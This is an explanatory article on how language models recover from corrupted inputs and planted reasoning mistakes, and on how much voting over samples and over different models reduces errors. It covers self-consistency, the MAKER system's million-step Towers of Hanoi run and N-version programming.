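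Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples, made the number model much more tolerant of corruption. The original model's accuracy fell to 50% when about 40% of the numbers were corrupted. After fine-tuning on sequences with half their numbers corrupted, its accuracy fell to 50% only when 90% were corrupted, and its accuracy on intact sequences barely changed, at 99.7%. But fine-tuning with 90% of the numbers corrupted lowered accuracy on intact sequences to 60.0%. When Garg and Beck fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model on corrupted text, it usually became more robust too, but the gains depended on the task and the type of damage.

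### Mistakes planted in the reasoning

Researchers test whether a model recovers from a wrong step by inserting a mistake into its reasoning text and letting it continue as if it had written the mistake itself.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on mathematics problems. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, and another model then altered this opening, for example by moving a decimal point, swapping an operator or changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". In one problem, the altered text gave the overtime rate as 1.5 times normal pay. Llama 3.3 used the wrong rate for a sentence, then wrote that the problem specified 1.2 and recalculated.

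The table shows, for five of the models, the percentage of GSM8K problems solved with no alteration, with an alteration in the model's own opening, and with an alteration in another model's opening.

| Model | No alteration | Own opening altered | Another model's opening altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
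| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

The small models almost always failed after one detail was altered, but the change hardly affected R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek. QwQ, another reasoning model, recovered well when the altered text was its own but poorly when another model had written it. Silver and colleagues suspect that QwQ's self-checking depends on a familiar writing style. This weakness could matter in pipelines where one model finishes what another has started. The researchers also warn that the planted mistakes may be easier to spot than the ones models make naturally.

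### Ignoring, correcting and following a mistake

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) separates three outcomes after a mistake, because a correct final answer doesn't show how the model got past it. In a bypass, the model continues as if the mistake were not there. In a self-correction, it points out the mistake and fixes it. In propagation, it builds on the mistake and gives a wrong answer.

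Researchers took a model's correct multi-step answers, changed one step in each, cut off everything after it and let the model continue. The table shows the results (%) for Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. MMLU tests knowledge of school and university subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Benchmark | Normal accuracy | Bypass | Self-correction | Propagation |
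|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| MMLU | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

The propagation column is the most trustworthy. Jia and Mu used another language model to tell most bypasses from self-corrections, and changing that model's instructions moved the share of bypasses among the recovered cases from 4.0% to 89.2%. In contrast, two human annotators agreed with each other in all 500 cases about whether the mistake had propagated. The automatic labels did overstate propagation on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, the annotators found propagation in 24% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K, so the order of the benchmarks stayed the same but the differences between them shrank.

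Jia and Mu conclude that a model relies more on its written reasoning as the task becomes harder for it. On an easy problem, it can often work out the answer without the written steps, so a wrong step does little harm. Their best evidence comes from comparisons that keep the type of task or mistake fixed. Within MMLU, where all questions have the same format, the share of errors that propagated ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in a set of questions on global facts. Altering numbers or operators led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. The size of the numerical change made almost no difference.

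They also report that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains. That figure is less convincing because they measured difficulty by which benchmark or task a question came from, so the figure also reflects every other difference between the benchmarks.

Propagation differed in other models. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, it was 12.4% on GSM8K and more than 60% on the other two benchmarks. In a small model trained on R1's reasoning, it was below 17% on all three. Early mistakes also propagated more often than late ones. In Gemma, propagation was 33.5% for mistakes a quarter of the way through the reasoning and 22.5% for mistakes three quarters of the way through.

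These results are hard to reconcile with those of Silver and colleagues. On GSM8K, the 9-billion-weight Gemma recovered from 96% of the planted mistakes, while the 27-billion-weight Gemma in the other experiment solved only 12% of the altered problems. Jia and Mu kept only questions that the model could answer, but this can't explain the gap, since the larger Gemma normally solves 90.8% of the problems. The two experiments probably introduced different kinds of mistakes. If only one number is changed, the correct values may still appear elsewhere in the text, but changing a phrase can turn the problem into a different one.

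The two experiments also differ on how problem difficulty affects recovery. Most of the models that Silver and colleagues tested kept a larger share of their normal accuracy on competition mathematics than on GSM8K. One possible reason is that 100 tokens cover much of the solution to a short school problem but only the beginning of a competition solution, which leaves more room to recover. Any recovery rate therefore depends heavily on how the experimenter planted the mistake.

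### A model's own mistakes

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out long private reasoning before they answer. They put a false sum, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of the reasoning, then checked the reasoning's conclusion and the final answer separately. In one case the reasoning ended with an answer of $20, but the model gave the user the correct answer, $18.

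Three models trained on R1's reasoning reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but still gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of the GSM8K runs. They corrected the mistake within the reasoning in fewer than 6% of runs. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, corrected 42.7% of the GSM8K mistakes in its reasoning and another 20.1% only in the final answer.

The models might have remembered the answers to well-known test questions or solved the problem again from scratch. Phan and colleagues tried new questions to rule out memory and hid the original question to rule out a fresh solution. The effect persisted in both tests. But hiding the question doesn't fully rule out a fresh solution, because the model could still recalculate if the reasoning repeats the question's numbers.

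This recovery almost disappeared when no mistakes were planted. The 8-billion-weight model reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of its ordinary GSM8K runs and still gave a correct final answer in 1.9% of all runs, so it recovered from about one in nine of its own mistakes. The other three models recovered from between 5% and 9%. The difference may partly come from the questions, because a planted mistake can land in an easy problem, while natural mistakes are concentrated in problems that the model finds hard, where Jia and Mu found that mistakes propagate more.

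One possible remedy is to show models many mistakes during training, along with their corrections. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried this with three small models on four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku. They inserted one to four wrong steps into a fifth of the training solutions and followed each wrong step with the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They trained the models to produce the sentence and the correction but not the wrong step.

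Accuracy rose by less than five percentage points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by about ten points for two models and not at all for the third. The models had learned to notice planted mistakes in Sudoku, but not natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the planted mistakes, but only 8% of those made by a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions. In multiplication, it recognised 78% of these natural mistakes and corrected 40%. When a model announced a mistake but failed to correct it, it almost always repeated the same wrong step.

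The planted mistakes resembled natural ones but occurred in different places. Wu and colleagues generated 10,000 planted mistakes for each natural mistake in a sample, and in more than 95% of cases at least one matched it exactly. A randomly planted mistake usually falls in a step that the model can do, so a second attempt gives the right result. A natural mistake falls where the model's own calculation goes wrong, and a second attempt may repeat it because the weights and context are the same. Generating the first token twice from a damaged KV cache has the same weakness.

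This also explains why fine-tuning on corrupted sequences could work for Garg and Beck. Their test damage, like their training damage, was random and came from outside the model. Wu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results on its own attempts, teaches correction better because the model practises on its own mistakes. R1's strong results fit this explanation, but none of these experiments compared the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

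### Repair can hide the fault

Researchers often judge a component's importance by removing it and measuring how much performance drops. If later layers silently compensate, an important component can look unimportant. Rushing and Nanda think this seldom prevents researchers from finding the main components, which matter so much more than the rest that even their reduced effects stand out. Borderline components are easier to misjudge. Operators face a similar risk if they test a damaged model only on easy questions, because the model may pass even though it has less capacity to absorb the next fault.

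Jia and Mu point out that checking the written reasoning for mistakes can cause false alarms on easy tasks, when the model never uses the wrong step. On hard tasks the alarm would be justified, but the model may finish its wrong answer before anyone can intervene. Hidden recovery can also leave an error in the written reasoning. In the run that ended with the correct $18, the reasoning still concludes $20. If the harness keeps that reasoning and later summarises it, the wrong figure could return in the next task.

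The model's activations may give better warning. Garg and Beck trained simple classifiers to tell from the activations whether a prompt was corrupted. The classifiers scored a random corrupted prompt higher than a random intact one roughly 96% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the model often still answered correctly. An operator could therefore record damage that the model had masked, at least for types of corruption that the classifier had seen in training.

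Predicting which damaged prompts would lead to a wrong answer was harder, with an average score of 0.78. When Garg and Beck flagged the riskiest tenth of the prompts, 58% to 77% of them failed, but these made up only 16% to 33% of all failures. Such flagging can help decide which prompts deserve a more resource-intensive check, but it would miss most failures.

Using activations to correct the model is harder still. Jia and Mu could predict propagation from Gemma's activations with 86.2% accuracy, but when they tried to prevent it by adding fixed patterns of numbers to the activations as the model wrote, even the strongest setting changed the outcome in only 14 of 57 cases of propagation. Phan and colleagues report more success with a pattern calculated from runs with hidden recovery, which made their models better at detecting mistakes. They used different models and tasks, so it is unclear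 whether their method would stop the propagation that Jia and Mu observed.

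## When does voting over several samples remove wrong answers?

A model that fails to catch its own mistake in one attempt may avoid it in the next, so a pipeline can sample several answers to the same question and take a vote. John von Neumann studied voting among computing machines in a 1956 paper on building reliable systems from unreliable parts. His simplest design took a majority vote among three identical machines, an arrangement engineers now call triple modular redundancy and use in satellites and aircraft.

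Von Neumann saw that the voting component can fail too, which limits the reliability of the whole system. In a language-model pipeline, the voter is often a few lines of ordinary code that count matching answers, and it rarely fails. The harder problem is that the samples may agree on a wrong answer.

### Two out of three

Suppose each of three copies is right with probability p, the copies fail independently, and there is only one possible wrong answer. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two can be right in three ways, each with probability p²(1 − p). The majority is therefore right with probability

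p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

If three independent samples are each correct with probability p, at least two are correct with probability 3p² − 2p³. When p = 0.9, this is 0.972, so majority voting cuts the rate of wrong answers from 10% to 2.8%. When p = 0.4, it is 0.352, which is worse than asking once. Voting changes the probability of a correct answer by p(1 − p)(2p − 1), so it helps only when p is above 0.5.

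If the copies err independently, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right when each copy's chance of being right, p, is above 0.5, and less likely when p is below 0.5. With five copies, the majority is right with probability 0.991 when p = 0.9 and 0.317 when p = 0.4. The French mathematician Condorcet proved the general result for juries in 1785.

### When wrong answers scatter

Researchers at Google applied the idea to language models in 2022 and called it self-consistency. The software samples several chains of reasoning at a temperature above zero, discards the reasoning, and returns the most common final answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the best-known result, in which voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

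Most questions have more than one possible wrong answer, which makes it easier for the right answer to win a vote. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over six wrong answers. In three samples, the right answer gets at least two votes with probability 0.352. With probability 0.36, it appears once alongside two different wrong answers, and a random choice among the three picks it a third of the time. Voting is therefore right with probability 0.352 + 0.12 = 0.472, compared with 0.4 for a single attempt. With enough samples, the right answer almost always wins, because each wrong answer gets only about a quarter as many votes.

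The right answer wins the vote if it has a plurality, meaning more votes than any other answer, even without a majority. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, work out that with many samples from one model, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often to that question. If that answer is right, the chance of losing the vote shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows, but if it is wrong, more samples make a wrong result more certain.

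Voting over several samples can raise a model's total score while making its results worse on most questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions. On 60 of them, the model is right 10% of the time and usually gives the same wrong answer. On the other 40, it is right 70% of the time. A single attempt gets 6 + 28 = 34 questions right on average. A vote over a very large number of samples gets none of the first group right and all of the second, for a score of 40.

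*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares a single sample with a vote over 64 samples for two small models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. These shares don't show whether voting lowered the overall score, since large gains on a few questions can outweigh small losses on many.

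Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, distinguish slips in reasoning, which vary from sample to sample, from gaps in knowledge, which produce the same mistake every time. Voting can remove only the slips, and the researchers have no way to tell the two apart beforehand. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tests two signals that take little compute, the agreement among a few samples and the model's uncertainty about individual tokens, and neither identifies the questions on which voting helps.

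### When samples are too similar

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion weights, using up to 30 samples per question. They told the models to answer first and then explain briefly. On GSM8K, the average accuracy of a single sample was 34.3%. At least one of 30 samples was right on 54.4% of the questions, but going from two samples to 30 raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

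The theory closely predicted these results. Fortuna and Bertalanič estimated how often each model gave each answer to each question, then used those estimates to calculate how accurate a vote would be. Across 650 combinations of model, task and number of samples, the calculated accuracy differed from the measured accuracy by 0.48 points on average.

Raising the temperature makes samples more varied, but this does not necessarily make the vote more accurate. For one Qwen model, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the chance that at least one of 30 samples was right but did not change the accuracy of the vote. The more varied samples were spread over different wrong answers, and the most common answer stayed the same.

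Two of the 13 models reason before they answer, regardless of the instructions. Voting over 30 samples raised their scores by 7.2 and 2.8 points, while the other 11 changed by between −1.0 and +1.0. Voting can correct errors when different chains of reasoning go wrong in different places, and a model that answers immediately has less opportunity to vary.

A pipeline can average numerical estimates instead of counting votes, but averaging doesn't remove an error that the samples share. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked ten of the models for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. For each question, samples from one model clustered around the same wrong value. This shared bias accounted for about 87% of the squared error, so averaging reduced the error by only about 6%.

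### Voting with stronger models

Voting improves accuracy less when a model is already right most of the time. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, 20 samples improved the smaller model's score by 0.4%. On MATH500, the larger model scored 98% with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15, but 15 samples used about 15 times as many tokens as one.

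Loo concludes that routine voting has become wasteful. The study is small, with only 250 questions for the smaller model, and another language model, rather than a program counting votes, chose the most consistent answer. The results can also be read more favourably, since voting reduced the share of wrong answers on MATH500 from 2% to 0.4%, removing four fifths of the mistakes.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares voting over eight samples per problem in eight model setups, four with a reasoning mode and four without. On MATH500, voting added 1.1 points for the reasoning setups and 3.5 points for the others, but the reasoning setups started much closer to 100%. As a share of the possible improvement, the gains were almost identical, at 25.0% and 24.9%.

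The study also found that a model's wrong answers match more often when it uses reasoning. Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights, so differences in training or size can't explain the result. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers match. For example, if four wrong samples give 12, 12, 12 and 15, three of the six possible pairs match, so the value is 0.5. Turning reasoning on raised this probability in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five sets of questions. On MATH500, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the smaller model.

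Matching wrong answers are harder to outvote, but the reasoning models made fewer mistakes. On average across the ten comparisons, fewer than half the samples were right on 36.9% of problems without reasoning and 13.6% with it. These two effects roughly cancelled, so voting achieved about the same share of the possible improvement with and without reasoning.

These findings are consistent with those of Fortuna and Bertalanič, although the two sets of results seem at first to disagree about whether reasoning helps voting. Fortuna and Bertalanič made most of their models answer before explaining, which left little variation between samples. Althoubi's setups without a reasoning mode solved 84% to 90% of MATH500, so they probably worked through the problems in their ordinary replies.

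Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to the samples in which the model seems more confident. Across all eight setups and five sets of questions, none of the 280 combinations reliably beat a plain vote, and weighting changed the result in only 1.5% of cases. In the smaller Qwen3 model, one of the confidence signals, a high probability for the answer's tokens, predicted a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

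*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried to make mistakes less alike by prompting each sample to use a different strategy, such as working backwards. It reports that this did not help in a mathematics competition and that the choice of model mattered much more. With an average correlation of 0.3 between mistakes, eight attempts are equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

### One step per call

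A small gain in accuracy can matter more in a long task than on an exam. If 100 independent steps must all be right, cutting the rate of wrong answers from 2% to 0.4% raises the chance of success from 13% to 67%. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that such calculations overstate the risk of failure for ordinary text, because only about 9% of tokens depend strongly on distant context and errors in the other tokens do little lasting damage. Their argument applies less when each step starts from the exact result of the previous one.

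The Towers of Hanoi puzzle is a task of this kind. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 moves and 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, reasoning models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks in a single answer, but almost never with many more.

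*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disk puzzle. It makes a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the new position. Because the prompt omits the rest of the task's history, it stays short and mistakes in earlier reasoning can't mislead the model.

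For each move, MAKER keeps sampling until one response has k more votes than any other. Meyerson and colleagues call this rule first-to-ahead-by-k. With k = 3, a score of 3–0 ends the vote, but 3–1 does not. Doubtful moves therefore get more votes than easy ones.

MAKER also discards responses that look unreliable, which the team calls red-flagging. It throws away a malformed response and samples again, rather than adding a missing bracket as ordinary software might, because a format error often means the model's reasoning had already gone wrong. It also discards responses longer than 750 tokens. In one long response, the model treated a disk as free to move even though a smaller one lay on top of it. It found three legal moves, although the instructions specified that there would be exactly one, then repeated the same arguments until it reached the 2,048-token limit.

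### The formulas

The formula for the vote assumes that each valid response is right with probability p and that all the wrong responses agree with each other, which is the worst case. Every vote ends with a lead of k. Consider a sequence that ends with the right answer ahead, after j wrong votes and j + k right ones. Its probability is p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Swapping right and wrong turns it into a sequence that the wrong answer wins, with probability p^j × (1 − p)^(j+k). The ratio between the two is always (p/(1 − p))^k, whatever the value of j. The right answer therefore wins with probability

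p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For p = 0.9 and k = 2, this gives a 0.988 probability of a correct answer after an average of 2.44 votes. A majority of three is right less often, at 0.972, and uses more votes because it takes a third vote even when the first two agree.

If the task has s steps and the votes at different steps are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability

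(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

The expected cost is approximately

c × s × k / (v × (2p − 1))

where c is the cost of one response and v is the share of responses that pass the red-flag checks. The table applies these formulas to the 20-disk puzzle, assuming p = 0.99.

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a wrong answer wins one step | Chance that all steps are right | Expected valid votes |
|---|---|---|---|
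| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero | 1.05 million |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero | 2.14 million |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.21 million |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.28 million |

Raising the required lead, k, from 3 votes to 4 takes about a third more samples and makes a task that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. Each additional vote of lead makes a wrong result at any one step about 99 times less likely, so the task can be about 99 times as long at the same reliability. The required k therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the total number of samples grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

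Voting works only if each call does very little. If a call produces m steps, two responses match only when all m steps match. The cost in the formula then rises by a factor of about 1/p^(m−1), ignoring small changes in k. With p = 0.99, this factor is 2.7 for 100 steps per call and about 23,000 for 1,000.

### The 20-disk run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rates of several models on a sample of steps and used the cost formula to choose among them. By that formula, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, was the cheapest of the proprietary models. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer mistakes per step, but each of its responses cost more. They set k = 3, which is enough, according to the formula, for a 95% chance of success if the model is wrong on fewer than about one step in 270. They used a temperature of zero for the first vote and 0.1 for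 the rest.

MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. The first three votes settled most steps, and the number of undecided steps then fell exponentially, as the theory predicts. A simpler rule that accepts the first answer to reach three votes would also have solved the puzzle.

However, mistakes did not occur independently. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If the model errs on one step in 1,000, independent mistakes should coincide on about one step in a million, so they expected no more than one or two such steps in the whole run. They found far more when they allowed long responses, especially if the software repaired malformed ones. Red-flagging removed some of these double mistakes but had little effect on the average error rate, because so few responses were very long.

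Step 10,241 needed 18 rounds of voting. The correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In two incorrect sample responses, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. Both made the same move but wrote down different new positions, so the software counted them as different answers. This split the wrong votes and made it easier for the right answer to win.

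For a vote to remain undecided after 17 rounds with k = 3, at least eight votes must be wrong. That would practically never happen if the model's usual error rate applied to this step. The error rate evidently varies between steps, and the average hides the difficult ones. With more samples for step 10,241, the right answer extended its lead. If the wrong answer had been more common than the right one there, more votes would have confirmed the wrong answer, and one such step is enough to ruin the task.

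### What no failures can prove

This problem had not appeared in a pilot test. The researchers ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on each of 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and it got no step wrong both times. They took this as evidence that errors in different samples were sufficiently independent.

This result rules out very little. If double mistakes occur at a rate r per step, the chance of seeing none in n steps is (1 − r)^n, or roughly e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n trials without an event, one can say with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the pilot, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which would still allow about 315 double mistakes in the full puzzle. The pilot therefore couldn't distinguish independent mistakes from ones that coincided hundreds of times more often.

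By the same rule, the successful run's failure rate per step is probably below about 3 in a million, since it had no wrong result in 1,048,575 steps. If the rate were at that upper limit, another run would succeed only about 5% of the time. The rapid decline in undecided steps makes such a high rate unlikely, but a few repeated runs would be more convincing than one.

### Less orderly tasks

The experiment tested whether a model can carry out a known procedure, which the prompt gave as two rules. If the previous move did not involve disk 1, the smallest disk, the model should move disk 1 to the next peg in a fixed order. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that leaves disk 1 in place. A short conventional program can follow the same rules, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the puzzle as a test of reliability over many steps, separate from a model's ability to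 find a strategy.

The task was also already divided into steps. Every step had one right answer, so the software could compare responses exactly. The researchers knew all the right answers in advance, so they could measure p before choosing a model and a value for k. A company using agents to process insurance claims would have to find a suitable way to divide the work itself, estimate p from examples someone has checked, and allow for some steps being much harder than others.

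Exact comparison fails when there are many acceptable answers. Ten good summaries of a contract will probably all differ, so none would get ahead by three votes. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to decide which responses mean the same thing. This makes the voter itself unreliable, the problem that von Neumann identified in 1956.

Another version of MAKER also divides the problem itself. Some agents propose ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others vote on the proposals, and the system repeats this until the parts are small enough to solve. With enough votes, it solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. People don't have to split the problem in advance, but multiplication still has one right answer and a well-known method.

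There still seem to be no independent replications on less orderly tasks. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) treats MAKER as an example of a more general theory about cross-checking agents, but calls the match only structural, because the theory's checks are deterministic and MAKER's votes are random samples.

The closest available evidence comes from voting on the results of long searches rather than on each step. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) reports forty runs of a research agent on 830 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark that requires searching through many documents. The agent answered 54.1% of the questions correctly in an average run. It answered 21.2% correctly in every run and 13.5% in none.

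At least one run found the right answer to the remaining 86.5% of questions, so a perfect method of choosing among the forty answers would have raised accuracy by more than 30 points. A majority vote could not do this, because on many questions the runs converged on the same wrong answer. When only a minority of runs are right, the system needs a check that can recognise the right answer.

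## Do different models fail independently?

Samples from one model often share the same wrong answer, so a pipeline may do better by querying several different models. Companies train their models separately, so when one model gets a question wrong, the others might still get it right. In the 1970s, software engineers proposed running several separately written programs side by side, in the similar hope that different programmers would make different mistakes.

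### N-version programming

In 1978, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming to address the bugs that identical copies of a program share. N teams write the program from the same specification without consulting each other. The system runs all the versions on the same input and takes the majority result. The method depends on the conjecture that independent teams will rarely make mistakes that cause similar errors at the same point.

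Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two early uses of multi-version programming. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red when the programs' outputs differed. Both systems had a safe fallback, so they only needed to detect a failure, but they would have missed one in which both programs gave the same wrong output.

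Some supporters expected voting to save money as well. If the other versions could outvote a bad one, each version could be less reliable and would need less testing. One proposal was to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists. These savings depended on versions rarely failing together, which no earlier experiment had been designed to test.

### Twenty-seven programs

In Knight and Leveson's test, published in 1986, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar reflections, checked 15 conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each program got a different set of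 tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared them with a 28th program that had been through several million tests. Each program had to produce 241 results per input, including the launch decision. A program counted as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its results differed from the reference program's. A coincident failure occurred when at least two programs failed on the same input.

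Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. If programs with that average rate failed independently, this would almost never happen in a million tests. A statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Voting still helped a great deal. The average failure rate for groups of three versions was 0.00004, about a seventeenth of the 0.0007 rate for one version. If the failures had been independent, the group rate would have been roughly 3 × 0.0007², or 0.0000015. The actual rate was more than 20 times as high.

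### The critics

Avižienis and several of his former students objected to the experiment for years. In 1990, Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Some critics objected that casual classroom programming had produced poor versions, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed far less often than those in the critics' own published experiments, at least where the critics had reported failure rates. A project led by NASA later produced 20 versions at four universities, using a method close to the one the critics recommended. It also found that failures were not independent. Its three-version groups failed at a rate of 0.0002, compared with 0.006 for single versions.

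The critics also cited an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which 82 faults were removed from six programs before acceptance and only one pair was identical. But a voter compares outputs, and two different faults can make programs give wrong outputs for the same input. Many of the faults that made the 27 programs fail together were dissimilar and in unrelated parts of the code.

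Another critic argued that a group fails only if the majority agree on the same wrong result, whereas Knight and Leveson counted any input on which most versions failed, even if their results differed. The distinction matters for safety because a railway signal that turns red after a disagreement has avoided an accident. Knight and Leveson answered that a system also fails if it gives no result when one is required, since voting is supposed to keep the service running.

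They claimed only that the assumption of independence had failed for this problem, and that reliability predictions based on that assumption might be too optimistic. They did not conclude that N-version programming was useless.

### Some inputs are hard for everyone

David Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained in 1985 how programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate. In their model, every input has a difficulty, which is the probability that a newly written version will fail on it. Versions fail independently on any particular input, but their failures are correlated across all inputs because each version is more likely to fail on the difficult ones.

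Suppose 90% of inputs never cause a failure and each of the other 10% makes a version fail with probability 0.4. The average failure rate is 4%. Two versions both fail on 0.1 × 0.4², or 1.6%, of inputs, which is ten times the 0.04², or 0.16%, expected if they failed independently. A majority vote of three fails on 3.5% of inputs, although the usual formula, which assumes independence, predicts less than 0.5%.

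In general, if p is the average failure rate, the probability that two versions both fail is

p² + the variance of the difficulty

Models would fail independently only if every input were equally difficult. Even with separate training, an input may be difficult for language models because the question is ambiguous, the answer is newer than the training data, or a misconception is common on the web.

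### How many voters is a group worth?

The correlation ρ measures how closely two models' successes and failures match. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. In the example above, dividing the variance of 0.0144 by p(1 − p) = 0.0384 gives ρ = 0.375.

If N estimates have the same variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. An average of M independent estimates has variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

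N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Fifteen models with ρ = 0.5 are worth 15/8, or 1.875, independent ones. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ.

| Models | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 1.19 |
| 15 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Limit | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured a correlation ρ between 0.64 and 0.93 for groups of samples drawn from a single model, so 30 samples were worth between 1.07 and 1.53 independent ones. Their best mixture of five different models had ρ = 0.37 and was worth two independent samples.

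The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for votes. In the worked example, the limit is 1/0.375, or about 2.7 voters. Yet only 40% of versions fail on a hard input, so a very large vote would get every input right. If 60% failed, the same vote would get every hard input wrong. A vote's accuracy therefore depends on how many inputs *most* of the models fail on, which ρ alone doesn't determine.

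Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate this limit for true-or-false questions. They give each model a hidden score on each question, made up of a part that all models share and a part of its own, and the model answers wrongly if the score falls below a threshold. Here ρ is the correlation between hidden scores. With infinitely many models, the individual parts cancel, but the shared part still leads most models astray on some questions. The remaining error rate is

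Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ)

where e is the error rate of one model and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For models that are wrong 20% of the time with ρ = 0.5, the threshold is −0.84, dividing by √0.5 gives −1.19, and 11.7% of the curve lies below that. Even the best way of combining infinitely many such models would leave more than half of the original errors.

### Programs written by twelve models

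N-version programming stayed rare because writing a program five times costs about five times as much as writing it once. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether these versions fail independently. The researchers had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, using three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Like Knight and Leveson, they first removed unusable versions, which made up 40.8% of the programs.

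If two programs each fail three of ten tests at random, they share 3 × 3/10 = 0.9 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Two programs that fail the same three tests score 3, because their overlap is three standard deviations above the average expected by chance. The mean score over all pairs was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Part of this difference arises because there were about twice as many edge cases, and the score rises with the number of tests even when the correlation stays the same.

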